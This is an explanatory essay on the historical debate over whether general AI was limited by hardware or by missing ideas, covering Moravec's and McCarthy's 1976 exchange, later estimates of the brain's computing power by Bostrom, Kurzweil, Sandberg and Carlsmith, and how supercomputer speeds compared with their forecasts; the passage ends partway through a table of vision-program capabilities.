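# Hardware or Insight: How Early AI Risk Writers Disagreed About What General AI Was Waiting For

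## The two views, and how Moravec and McCarthy stated them in 1976

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans can do. Earlier writers called it "human-level AI" or "strong AI". Writers on AI and its dangers argued for decades about why nobody had built one. One camp thought computers were far too slow compared with a brain. The other thought programmers did not understand intelligence well enough to program it, and that faster computers would not solve that problem.

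The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher Nick Bostrom took the compute-centric view that available hardware is the main constraint on when AGI arrives. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", held the insight-centric view that the main constraint is missing ideas about how intelligence works. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI as a threat to humanity, later took the same view as McCarthy. Which view is right affects how much warning people will get. Hardware has improved at a fairly steady rate, so if hardware is the main constraint, people can roughly estimate when AGI will arrive from the trend in computer prices. A missing idea could come in any year, and if it comes late, existing computers may already be far faster than AGI requires.

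### Compute, and what it is spent on

Compute is the amount of calculation a program has available or uses. Early writers mostly measured it as a speed, in operations per second (ops) or millions of instructions per second (MIPS). One MIPS is roughly 10^6 ops. Researchers today also measure total compute in FLOPs. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers with fractional parts.

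They need totals because a modern AI system uses compute at two stages. Developers use training compute once, to adjust the model's internal numbers over an enormous quantity of examples. Each later use of the model takes running compute. In 1976 almost nobody in AI had reason to separate the two, since people wrote programs by hand, and asking whether a computer was fast enough meant asking whether it could run the finished program at a useful speed.

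Moore's law is the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. The writers in this dispute use the term more loosely, to mean the regular doubling of the computing power a fixed sum of money can buy. The usual figure for the doubling time is 18 months.

### The question as an inequality

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an essay written as a dialogue with an imagined Moravec, treated the timing of AGI as the product of three factors. One is the computing power available over time, which looks steady on a graph. Another is the growth of knowledge about cognition and algorithms, which is much harder to measure. The last is a function that nobody can see: how much computing power it takes to create AGI at any given level of knowledge. Yudkowsky gave these in words. In symbols, AGI becomes possible at the first time t when

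C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

where C(t) is the available compute, K(t) is the state of knowledge, and R(K) is the compute that builders with that knowledge would require. R can only fall as K rises, because people who learn a better method may still use the old one. C and R have to be in the same unit, and a system that needs training has to pass the test twice, once for training compute and once for running compute.

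People can plot only the left side. Yudkowsky complains that people who forecast AGI from hardware plot it and guess the right side.

Much of the quarrel over hardware comes from running together four claims that say different things about this inequality:

1. *Hardware is necessary.* No knowledge that people could attain would bring R(K) down to what today's machines offer, so C has to grow.
2. *Hardware is sufficient.* Growth in C will close the gap using the ideas people already have. A softer version allows that new ideas are needed but expects them to follow once researchers have big machines to experiment on.
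3. *Hardware is the largest changing input.* Whatever AGI turns out to need, compute is the ingredient whose quantity has changed most.
4. *Existing hardware is already enough.* Some attainable K makes R(K) no larger than the C of today, and the whole delay is a delay in K.

The necessity claim and the "already enough" claim contradict each other if they are about the same year. But someone may think that AGI needs both a machine a thousand times faster and an idea that no machine will supply. The claim that compute is the input that has changed most describes the past, and it doesn't settle whether more compute is necessary or sufficient. Carl Shulman, who has worked on AI forecasting, argued for it in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. He wrote that compute had grown by many orders of magnitude while the human labour going into AI and its supporting software had grown by only a few, so forecasters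 should give compute the most attention. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected that a constant number of researchers still produces new algorithms every year. Labour corresponds to the rate at which K rises, so K can keep rising while labour stays constant.

A new idea can substitute for years of hardware progress. Suppose that R is a million times C and that compute doubles every 18 months. If knowledge doesn't advance, closing the gap takes about 20 doublings (2^20 is 1,048,576), or about 30 years. An idea that cuts R a thousandfold removes about 10 of those doublings and shortens the wait to about 15 years.

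In general the wait is 1.5 × log₂(R/C) years, so a tenfold change in R or C moves the date by about five years. The hardware argument infers an expected date for AGI from an expected date for brain-matching machines. It appealed to its proponents in large part because they could misjudge the brain's computing power by a factor of ten and be off by only about five years. The logarithm gives them very little protection if R(K) at the present state of knowledge is wrong by a factor of a trillion, or if no finite amount of compute would be enough.

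### What AI researchers believed before Moravec

For its first 25 years, the field leaned towards the view that existing hardware was already enough. Alan Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), held that the problem was "mainly one of programming" and that machines probably did not need to be faster, since their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He was comparing individual parts. A brain has billions of cells working at once, while the first computers did one thing at a time. McCarthy and his co-authors were a little more guarded in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), which gave the field its name. They allowed that the computers of the time might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but said the major obstacle was "our inability to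 write programs taking full advantage of what we have."

Moravec came to Stanford as a student in the early 1970s, and McCarthy became his adviser. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, a short memoir of his own forecasts, that McCarthy wrote in many essays that existing computers were sufficient for human-level AI and that the field lacked only some theoretical breakthroughs. McCarthy joked that these would require 2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins. Moravec was meanwhile trying to make a computer see in stereo, which the laboratory's mainframe could not do in real time. He concluded that computers were even further from doing the work of a whole nervous system.

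The mainframe was a PDP-10, made by Digital Equipment Corporation and by then the standard machine for AI research. The KA model, which Moravec used for his calculations, ran at about 1 MIPS and had cost about half a million dollars new. His experience with the machine explains much of his argument. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), a popular essay that he revised in 1978, Moravec described a program meant to drive a vehicle past obstacles using a television camera. The program took several minutes to process each frame. To find out whether a change had helped, he often had to process tens of frames, which took hours. Many of his ideas for improving the program would have slowed it by another factor of 10 or 100, so he could not reasonably try them, because a typical run would have lasted days or weeks.

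### Moravec's argument

In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, dated 12 May, Moravec (1976) began by arguing that intelligence had evolved separately several times. The octopus and the crow come from lines that split from ours long ago, and both solve problems that look hard. He reasoned that if blind evolution could produce intelligence more than once, designing it should be easier than people assumed. He added that the cleverest animals all had large nervous systems, with about a hundred billion neurons, compared with a million for a bee and a thousand for a slug.

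He then asked how far a PDP-10 fell short, and he took vision as his test because physiologists understood the retina better than the rest of the system. The sum has few steps:

- The optic nerve carries a million fibres, so he treated what the eye sends to the brain as a picture of a million pixels.
- Near the retina, a thin layer of neurons applies one simple operation to the whole picture, such as picking out edges. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as such a layer. Moravec assumed that it works the same way all the way through, and so performs a thousand such operations on each picture.
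- The eye handles about ten pictures a second. A thousand operations on ten pictures makes 10,000 million-pixel operations a second.
- On the PDP-10, a tightly hand-coded operation of this kind took at least 10 seconds on a picture of 256 × 256 pixels, which is a sixteenth of a million. A million-pixel picture would take 160 seconds, so the machine managed one operation every 160 seconds.

Ten thousand a second against one in 160 seconds is a ratio of 1.6 million. Moravec then made an allowance in the computer's favour. A general-purpose machine may skip the parts of a picture where an operation would tell it nothing, which the optic nerve cannot do. He granted "an order of magnitude" for this and brought the human visual system down to 100,000 PDP-10s. (A strict tenfold cut gives 160,000. He rounded.)

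Moravec's second estimate used information theory and covered the whole brain. He defined a machine's power as log₂(N)/t bits per second, where N is the number of equally likely states it could reach next in time t. In a microsecond, a PDP-10 could carry out one of 2^5 instructions on one of 2^4 registers and one of 2^18 memory locations, which gives 27 million bits a second. He reduced this to 8.5 million because many instructions give the same result in whatever order they run. For the brain, he assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not and able to change once a millisecond, which gives 40 × 10^12 bits a second. He called the ratio of the brain's power to the PDP-10's "about a million". It is nearer five million, and the neuron count is less than half of the hundred billion he had used a few pages earlier, but the estimate is so crude that neither discrepancy matters much.

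Moravec's millionfold gap was between a brain and a PDP-10 running ordinary programs. He remarked in passing that if someone rewired the machine's 100,000 or so switching devices for a single task, the same formula would give 10^12 bits a second, only 40 times short of the brain. He noted that rewiring would also greatly increase the programming time, but he didn't pursue the point. On his own figures, then, most of the gap came from not knowing how to lay out the circuits, or from not having the years to do it. In terms of the inequality, R depended heavily on K even in the essay that made the case for C.

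Moravec expected the millionfold increase in ten years, sooner than his own price data implied. He had collected prices going back to the $100 transistor of 1951 and found that the price of an electronic function had fallen tenfold every five years, which is a halving every 18 months. At that rate, a factor of a million takes 30 years, as in the worked example.

Moravec expected that by 1986 a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a million PDP-10s, if it was spent on many small computers instead of one large one. A small computer with memory, somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10, already sold for $1,000 in quantity, so a million dollars bought a thousand of them. That gave him a thousandfold of the millionfold increase he needed. He expected the rest to come from microprocessors, whose prices would fall as those of pocket calculators just had. A mass market would cut the price of computing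 a hundredfold in the next five years, and the usual tenfold drop would follow in the five after that. He spent the more technical part of the essay on a switching network to let that many processors exchange messages, and on languages to program them in.

All this concerns the arrival of human-equivalent hardware, a machine whose speed matches an estimate of the brain's useful computation. Moravec also needed a reason to expect the software for a thinking machine, and he drew an analogy with powered flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible. People who tried it without enough power for the weight, such as Samuel Langley with his steam-driven aircraft, found it "heartbreakingly difficult", but with enough power even a roof shingle will fly. Engineers worked out the finer points of lift and turbulence once they had bad aeroplanes to learn from. Moravec thought AI researchers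 working on small machines were trying to design the perfect aeroplane from first principles.

Moravec argued that faster computers would produce new ideas, not that they would make ideas unnecessary. With more power, researchers could run competing schemes side by side and use the results to improve them. Better compilers and better programs for symbolic mathematics would take over some of the labour, and the gains would go back into the same tools. The first results would be "inefficient kludges busily contributing to their own improvement", but the end product would be as clever as anything a theorist might design and would arrive sooner. In symbols, K rises faster when C is large. This is the softer version of the claim that hardware is sufficient, and Moravec made its condition explicit in the popular essay. He predicted that machines able to think as well as humans would begin to appear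 in ten years if software development kept pace, which he thought it should because big computers were great aids to programming.

Moravec also made a much stronger claim, that "known brute force solutions" existed for most AI problems and were impractical only because machines were slow. He closed the essay by attacking the people he thought were waiting for a theory. He wrote that many of the field's most influential figures wanted AI to be like theoretical physics, where someone would find the laws of intelligence and the machines would follow trivially. He called this an element of scientific snobbery, and asked where space travel would be if Goddard and von Braun had looked for the universal laws of rocket construction before building any rockets. He didn't name anyone on the other side, but McCarthy, who had made the joke about Newtons and Einsteins, was his adviser.

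### McCarthy's comments

McCarthy's reply is a file of short numbered remarks, *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence" by Hans Moravec* (1976), dated 29 May, seventeen days after the essay. He doubted Moravec's conclusions in general, for two reasons. He wrote that there was no guarantee that the current ideas in AI were adequate for human-level intelligence or vision, even with a billion times the present processing power, a thousand times what Moravec was asking for. He also thought that present computers, if programmed well enough, could achieve human-level intelligence "and perhaps human-level vision".

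McCarthy could consistently say both that a billion times more computing power might be too little and that existing computers might be enough, because the requirement, R, depends on knowledge, K. At the K of 1976, R might be more than a billion times C, but at some better K, R would be no more than C. He was saying that knowledge could reduce the requirement by a factor of more than a billion, which is worth some 45 years of hardware progress at 18 months a doubling. In this file, he gave no argument or number to support the claim about existing computers. He still held that opinion in *Basic Questions*, a later list of questions and answers for lay readers, where he wrote that the computers of 30 years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how" to program them. He was least sure about vision, the subject of Moravec's calculation, and put "perhaps" before it.

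He did have an argument against the brute-force solutions. Moravec's claim that they existed for most AI problems was, he wrote, "simply false", and Moravec's own arithmetic supplied a way to test it. If seeing consists of a thousand simple operations on a picture, and each takes the PDP-10 160 seconds, then the machine can see one picture completely in 160,000 seconds. That is about 44 hours. McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that amount of computer time. On the newer KL-10 it should take 32,000 seconds, under nine hours, "so the brute force solution of the vision problem should be demonstrable." (He also thought the allowance for skipping parts of the picture too small. He read it as a factor of 16, from 1.6 million down to 100,000, and demanded more.)

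This is a very good objection, because a correct program still gives the right answer on a slow computer, only later. If anyone had known which thousand operations to apply, they could have left a machine running over a weekend to interpret one photograph. Memory might have been a problem, since the PDP-10 held about 9.4 million bits and a million-pixel picture at eight bits a pixel would take up 8 million of them, but a patient programmer could have worked around that by using disks.

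The objection does less harm to the rest of Moravec's case. He wanted speed chiefly to try things, and a 44-hour run is more tolerable for one demonstration than for every trial in a research programme. At 160,000 seconds a frame, testing one idea on twenty frames would have tied up the whole machine for 37 days. For Moravec, a researcher who did not yet know the right thousand operations had to find them by trial and error, which meant running a great many others first.

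McCarthy seems to have seen the force of this point. Directly after giving his two reasons for doubt, he wrote that "the shortest path to artificial intelligence may well include the million-fold increase" that Moravec proposed. This is a considerable concession, but it is consistent with his position, because present computers can be enough to run the finished program even if faster ones are the quickest way to discover it. The claim that hardware is necessary is about the lowest value R could ever take, whereas his remark about the shortest path is about how K gets there.

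Moravec and McCarthy were closer than their slogans suggest, since both qualified their views. Moravec allowed that the field would need "occasional insights into sub-problems", and McCarthy allowed that raw computing power might be part of the fastest route. They still disagreed on two points that calculations about retinas could not settle. The first was whether the ideas of 1976, with some tinkering, would scale up to a mind. The second was where new ideas come from. Moravec expected them to come from engineering on big machines, while McCarthy expected somebody to think of them.

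McCarthy's remaining comments are brief and mostly critical. He shared "the general optimism" but objected that animals' having neural nets is no reason to build machines out of them, because evolution cannot reach every possible design. He added that he might have misunderstood and that Moravec might only be comparing nerves with hormones, which he was. Moravec had also written that modern man was "probably not" the most individually intelligent animal on the planet, and McCarthy answered that man probably was. In the 1978 version of the popular essay, the phrase is "perhaps not", and the sentence about known brute-force solutions is unchanged.

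### What became of the ten years

Human-equivalent hardware did not arrive in 1986. Moravec's explanation in the 2004 memoir exposes an ambiguity in C(t), because the ten-year figure assumed that somebody would pay for the hardware. He recalled imagining an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars, to wire together a million of Intel's new single-chip computers and use the growing machine "to evolve the algorithms". (The 1976 essay gives a lower figure of a million dollars, at the prices he expected for 1986. At the 1976 price of $1,000 each, a million machines would cost a billion.) By the end of the 1970s he could see that no such project would happen. He moved the date to about twenty years off, assuming that people would put as much effort into an AI supercomputer as the weapons laboratories put into theirs. By the mid-1980s he had given up on that too.

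Prices did keep falling, but AI laboratories bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. By Moravec's account, the computers available to AI researchers had stood at 1 MIPS for 20 years when he made his first estimate, and they stayed there for about 15 more, while the cost of that much power dropped from a million dollars to tens of thousands. The power of the fastest computer in the world, of the computer a fixed sum will buy, and of the computer on a researcher's desk can therefore grow at different rates, and a forecaster has to say which of them C(t) stands for. Moravec did this in his later forecasts by naming a price. In the mid-1980s he put the brain at 10^13 ops and expected a $10,000 computer to reach that by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he put the brain at 10^14 and expected a $1,000 computer to reach that by about 2030.

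The years that followed gave each side some support. The computing power available to robotics began to rise around 1990, and by the middle of the decade it had reached 100 MIPS in expensive workstations. Moravec reported that robots then began to succeed at things that had been "impossible dreams before", such as driving long distances fast. This fits the view that slow machines had been holding the field back, but it is his own testimony, and he does not try to separate the effect of better computers from that of twenty years of better methods. But his first figure for the brain had been about 10^12 ops, a million PDP-10s, and by the early 2000s several supercomputers could do more than ten times that, though none of them thought. In 2004 Virginia Tech assembled one from 1,100 Macintoshes for about six million dollars. Moravec answered that these supercomputers were not available for robotics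 work. Seegrid, a company he had co-founded, was then developing self-navigating vehicles that ran on about 10^9 ops, which by his numbers was the brainpower of a guppy.

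## Estimates of the brain's computing power and the dates drawn from them

In 1998 Moravec and Bostrom each published an estimate of the brain's computing power and drew dates from it. Moravec took a small part of the brain, worked out how many computer instructions would do its job, and scaled up. Bostrom counted the signals that pass between nerve cells and got a figure a thousand times higher. He thought the true figure was probably between the two.

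### Moravec's retina

The eye had been the yardstick in 1976 too, but by the late 1990s there were two more decades of robot vision programs to compare it with. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used them in a new sum:

- Each of the optic nerve's million fibres signals a difference in light over space or time in its own patch of the image, so the retina makes a million edge and motion detections per image.
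- Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for one such detection, which makes 100 million instructions per image.
- At ten images a second, as in 1976, that comes to a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 ops.

This is a hundred times his 1976 figure. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the higher estimate puts human-equivalent hardware about ten years later.

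Moravec used chess to check his estimate. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. A chess program on an ordinary computer used about 16,000 instructions per position, so for chess alone Deep Blue was equivalent to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and concluded that the match supported his estimate. The support is very weak, because the thirtieth is only Deep Blue's figure divided by the brain's, and nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency independently. If Moravec had put the brain at 10 million MIPS, the fraction would have been about a third, which sounds no less plausible.

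Moravec's figure of 10^14 ops allows 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. He was assuming very efficient programs that reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons does together. In the inequality C ≥ R(K), 10^14 is therefore the value of R(K) for builders who already know a good deal about what those groups do.

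### Bostrom's synapses

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, adopted Moravec's figure as his lower estimate. For the upper one he supposed that a program would have to simulate every neuron individually, and he counted events at the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another:

- 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each make 5 × 10^14 synapses.
- At an average of 100 signals a second, they carry 5 × 10^16 signals a second.
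- At 5 bits a signal, the total is 2.5 × 10^17 bits a second.

Bostrom gave the answer as 10^17 ops, so he rounded down by a factor of 2.5 and counted one bit as one operation. He wrote that the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, because the brain seems to be highly redundant. Large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise.

He also saw a difficulty with the lower figure. Programmers would have to know what a thousand-neuron group did before they could replace it with something that needed less computing power. If nobody could learn that without first building a whole brain, they could make the replacement only after human-level AI existed.

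### Bostrom's dates

The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12 ops. Bostrom extrapolated from it with two doubling times, the usual 18 months and the 12 months that the most recent data suggested. The number of doublings needed is log₂ of the target divided by 1.5 × 10^12, and reworking the dates on that basis gives the following:

| Target (ops) | Doublings | Date at 12 months | Date at 18 months | Bostrom's range |
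|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 6.1 | start of 2004 | start of 2007 | 2004 to 2008 |
| 10^17 | 16.0 | end of 2013 | end of 2021 | 2015 to 2024 |
| 2.5 × 10^17 | 17.3 | spring of 2015 | end of 2023 | none given |

His dates of 2015 and 2024 are a year or two too late for an estimate of 10^17, but they fit 2.5 × 10^17 almost exactly. He seems to have rounded the estimate in print but calculated the dates from the unrounded product. His date of 2008 is about a year late for no obvious reason. These differences are too small to affect his conclusion that the hardware would probably exist by the end of 2025 and perhaps as early as 2004. He allowed up to ten more years for leading AI laboratories to get machines of the same power.

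A bigger problem is that Bostrom thought Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond about 2012, although he knew of no direct reason for it to stop then. Only the dates for the lower figure fall within that limit.

In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom (2000) later restated the upper date on different assumptions. He used a slower doubling time of two years and still expected supercomputers to reach 10^17 ops before 2019. He started from Blue Gene, a computer that IBM planned to finish around 2005, and expected it to exceed 10^15 ops. If he had started from the best machine of 2000, which ran at about 10^13 ops, a two-year doubling would not have reached 10^17 until about 2027.

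### Why Moravec's date was later

Although Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power was lower than Bostrom's, he did not expect human-equivalent hardware to matter for AI until the 2020s. He agreed with Bostrom about supercomputers, writing that the biggest were already within a factor of a hundred of the brain and that their successors in ten years would be more than powerful enough. But he thought nobody would use them for AI, since it made no sense to tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to develop "one ersatz-human" when millions of cheap real ones were available. His forecasts in the 1990s were therefore for a $1,000 computer.

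That price accounts for the gap. Going from $20 million to $1,000 takes a factor of 20,000, or a little over 14 doublings. That is 14 years at one doubling a year, or 21 years at one every 18 months. Adding these to the table's dates of 2004 and 2007 gives 2018 to 2028.

Another passage in the same paper undermines Moravec's reason for waiting. He pointed out that a robot's learning, unlike an animal's, can be copied. A factory could process large sets of training examples on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, then copy the resulting programs and settings into any number of robots. If so, an expensive machine could produce far more than one ersatz human, which gives its owner a good reason to buy it before $1,000 computers are fast enough.

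Moravec distinguished training compute from running compute but did not apply the distinction in his forecast. If the robot needs 10^14 ops, the training machine in his example has 10^17, but his date is only for the robot's computer.

Moravec's factor of 1,000 is a ratio of computing speeds, so it can't be compared directly with modern ratios of total calculation. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, mentions an image-recognition network that took about 10^19 FLOP to train and uses about 10^10 to classify one image, a billion times less. A computer 1,000 times as fast as the robot's does about 2.6 billion times as much calculation in a month as the robot's does in a second.

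### Whether the retina is a fair sample

The retina is a convenient sample because researchers know roughly what it does and can measure its input and output, but it may not be typical of the brain. Carlsmith notes that signals in the retina flow almost entirely in one direction, and that it lacks some kinds of processing found in the branches of cortical neurons. He gives estimates of Moravec's type less weight partly because of such differences. Bostrom thought that any bias would probably make such estimates too high. He reasoned that evolution has presumably optimised a low-level task like finding edges, so he expected the cortex to be at least as redundant as the retina, and a program imitating it to save at least as much computation.

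It is also unclear whether 100 instructions per detection are enough for everything the retina does, or only for the part that robot builders had copied. Moravec's estimate comes to 1,000 instructions a second for each fibre of the optic nerve. Carlsmith cites neural networks that predict the activity of single cells, some of them in the retina, using between 10^7 and 10^10 FLOP a second per cell, which is at least 10,000 times as much. These networks show only that this much computation is sufficient, however, and he treats the results as weak evidence for a higher figure.

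Scaling by volume is harder to defend. By Moravec's own count, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neurons would have given him 10^12 ops for the brain, which the fastest supercomputer of December 1997 already exceeded. His dimensions also do not quite produce his volume ratio. The brain has 30,000 times the volume of a retina one centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, though he said the retina was smaller than that.

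Moravec's calculation does not count connections between neurons, though one argument for scaling by volume depends on them. On these figures, a neuron elsewhere in the brain takes up about a hundred times as much space as one in the retina, and presumably uses the space for more connections.

### Whether a synaptic signal is an operation

Bostrom's estimate counts synapses, and its weakest number is the average rate of 100 signals a second. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1. The best evidence for a low rate is the brain's limited energy supply. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and that an average of 13 would take more than the whole body consumes.

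The five bits are doubtful too. A spike either arrives or does not, and its immediate effect is to raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith reasons that a program can represent this with a single addition. With Bostrom's 5 × 10^14 synapses, Carlsmith's firing rates and one operation per signal, the total falls to between 5 × 10^13 and 5 × 10^14 ops. Moravec's 10^14 lies inside that range, so most of the gap between the two 1998 estimates came from an inflated firing rate.

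The agreement offers limited reassurance, because counting one addition per signal may leave out much of the brain's computation. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per signal to cover the gradual opening and closing of channels in the cell membrane and the changes involved in learning. A program that had to update every synapse each millisecond, even when no signal arrived, would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP a second.

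The program must also work out when each neuron fires. For the whole brain, this takes about 10^13 FLOP a second with a very simple rule and about 10^17 with the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, a standard description of the electrical behaviour of a nerve cell. One group needed a large neural network to predict the output of a detailed model of a single cortical neuron. If every neuron required that much computation, the brain would require 10^21 FLOP a second.

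Lowering the firing rate also makes memory more important. Bostrom had argued that speed would be the bottleneck, because computers have about one byte of memory for each operation per second, while a synapse handles 100 signals a second but probably stores only about a byte. At one signal a second or fewer, a simulation needs at least as many bytes as operations per second. Carlsmith mentions a researcher who could not store the 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths in his brain simulation, so his program regenerated the anatomy at every time step.

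### Estimates since 1998

Carlsmith summarises several estimates that Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, gave in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Kurzweil got 10^14 calculations a second, the same as Moravec, by scaling up from a program that locates sounds, and 10^15 by scaling up from a simulation of part of the cerebellum. For an upper limit, he assumed 10^16 synaptic events a second and 1,000 calculations per event, to cover complicated interactions within the neuron's branches, for a total of 10^19 calculations a second.

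Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, considered a different project. They proposed to scan a particular brain in detail and run a software copy of it. The cost depends on how much of the biology the copy has to include, and three of their levels show the spread:

| What the copy reproduces | FLOP a second | Earliest year, supercomputer trend | Earliest year, ordinary computer trend |
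|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of whole populations of neurons | 10^15 | 2008 | 2023 |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical state of each small section of a neuron | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |

The highest level in the roadmap that has a figure, the random behaviour of single molecules, needs 10^43.

These numbers are rough even for this subject. Carlsmith noticed that the method used elsewhere in the table would give 10^19 rather than 10^18, since 10^15 connections would each use 10 FLOP a thousand times a second. The two columns of dates are also not comparable. Sandberg and Bostrom label both as the year in which $1 million buys the machine, but their price formula for supercomputers gives the first column's dates only with a budget of about $100 million. For $1 million, it gives roughly 2015, 2026 and 2041.

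Much of the gap between 10^14 and 10^22 comes from different assumptions about what the builders know. Sandberg and Bostrom's brain emulation requires accurate data on the brain's parts and the rules by which each part changes, but hardly any understanding of how the parts produce thought. Moravec's programmers need far less computing power because they understand each group of a thousand neurons well enough to replace it. R therefore falls as K rises, so no measurement of the brain could yield one correct number for the compute that AGI requires.

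Carlsmith therefore asked a narrower question, namely what amount of computation would be enough to do the brain's tasks, given the right software. He compares this to estimating the bricks needed for a bridge by studying the only existing bridge, which may be made of steel. The exercise can show that 100,000 bricks would do, but it cannot show that 50,000 would not. (Yudkowsky's claim that brains waste most of their computation is about that second number.)

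After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith found 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP a second plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and put less than a 10% chance on the requirement exceeding 10^21. His case for a ceiling rests partly on the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which limits it to roughly 10^22 bit erasures a second.

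Carlsmith wrote the report partly to inform his colleague Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when people could afford to train such systems. His plausible range matches the one Bostrom gave in 1998, except that its lower end is ten times lower. The match is partly a coincidence, because Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's upper figure relies on the wrong firing rate, but he reaches the same number by allowing for more computation per signal.

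### When the hardware arrived

Supercomputers passed the lower figure, 10^14 ops, within Bostrom's predicted range of 2004 to 2008. In a postscript dated October 2005, he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 ops. The speed record had doubled about every 13 months since December 1997, close to the 13.5 months that Sandberg and Bostrom cite for 1993 to 2003 from the Top500, a ranking of the world's most powerful supercomputers. In 2000, Bostrom had based his date of 2019 on an expected machine about four times as fast as Blue Gene/L.

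The same postscript raised the possible upper limit. The Blue Brain project in Switzerland planned to simulate 10,000 cortical neurons in great detail on a computer of 2.3 × 10^13 ops. Bostrom calculated that a whole brain at that level would need about 2 × 10^19, a hundred times his own upper figure. (His total corresponds to about 10 billion neurons, roughly the number in the cortex. All 100 billion would need ten times as much.)

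Supercomputers passed 10^17 later, and the evidence for the date is less direct. Roadrunner, the fastest machine of June 2008, ran at about 10^15 FLOP a second, and Carlsmith gives about 4 × 10^17 for the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku in 2020. If growth was steady between the two, the record would have reached 10^17 in about 2017 and the unrounded 2.5 × 10^17 in about 2019. Both years are within Bostrom's range of 2015 to 2024. From 1997 to 2020 the record doubled about every 15 months, halfway between his two assumed doubling times, so the trend held for longer than he had been willing to count on.

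These comparisons treat an instruction, a synaptic operation and a FLOP as the same thing. Sandberg and Bostrom found that FLOPs per instruction vary between computers by a factor of at least a hundred, which alone could move the projected date of brain-level computing power by seven to ten years.

In a postscript of 2000, Bostrom wrote that what mattered was how much computing power a fixed sum, say $100 million, would buy. Fugaku and its development cost about $1 billion, and at that rate $100 million would have bought only 4 × 10^16 FLOP a second. But Carlsmith also lists the V100, a processor that delivered about 10^14 FLOP a second for about $10,000. If spent on these chips alone, $100 million would have bought about 10^18 FLOP a second.

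The V100 matched Moravec's estimate of the human brain's speed, but cost ten times the $1,000 he had forecast. If computing power per dollar doubled every 12 to 18 months, that speed would be available for $1,000 three to five years after 2020, which agrees with his forecast that this would happen in the 2020s.

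## Whether enough hardware would lead to general AI

A date for brain-matching computers becomes a date for AGI only if somebody will know what to run on them. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg made this assumption explicit in a talk in Munich in October 2010, where they set out the hardware argument as they had found it in Moravec and others. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarised it in these steps:

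1. By 2040 or so, Moore's law will have made processors with the power of a human brain cheap.
2. No more than 30 years after that, somebody will have built human-level AI.
3. Such an AI will set off an intelligence explosion, a rapid growth in machine intelligence once AIs do the work of improving AIs.
4. The explosion will therefore come by 2070.

In the written version, *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) forecast only as far as human-level AI. They allowed two decades for the software and arrived at a date before 2060. Both versions imply cheap hardware by about 2040. They differ only in how long the software takes, and nobody had a trend to extrapolate for that.

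Sandberg found the first premise "pretty plausible". He thought the third was moderately plausible, because people could copy a skilled AI and run it fast, and because evolution had not shaped humans to be good at AI research. Critics usually attacked the second premise.

In terms of the inequality C ≥ R(K), the first premise gives a date when C will match an estimate of the brain's compute. The second is that R(K) will be no larger than C within another 30 years. This is easier to satisfy than it sounds, because C would keep growing. If C doubles every 18 months, it will grow about a millionfold in 30 years, so builders in 2070 could succeed with a method that needs a million times as much compute as the brain. After 20 years, the method could need ten thousand times as much. The premise is false if nobody has a workable method by 2070, or if the known methods need more compute than is available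 then.

### Moravec's evidence from vision and speech

Moravec supported the second premise with the record of AI itself. He held that AI programs tended to improve as fast as researchers got faster machines, and he took his main example from thirty years of computer vision:

| Speed (MIPS) | What a vision program could do in real time |
|---|---|
| 1 | Track a white line, or a white spot on a mottled background |
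| 10 | Follow complex grey patches, as in cruise missiles and early self-driving vans |
| 100 | Follow a road |
| 1,000 | Form a coarse three-dimensional picture of the surroundings |
| 10,000 | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

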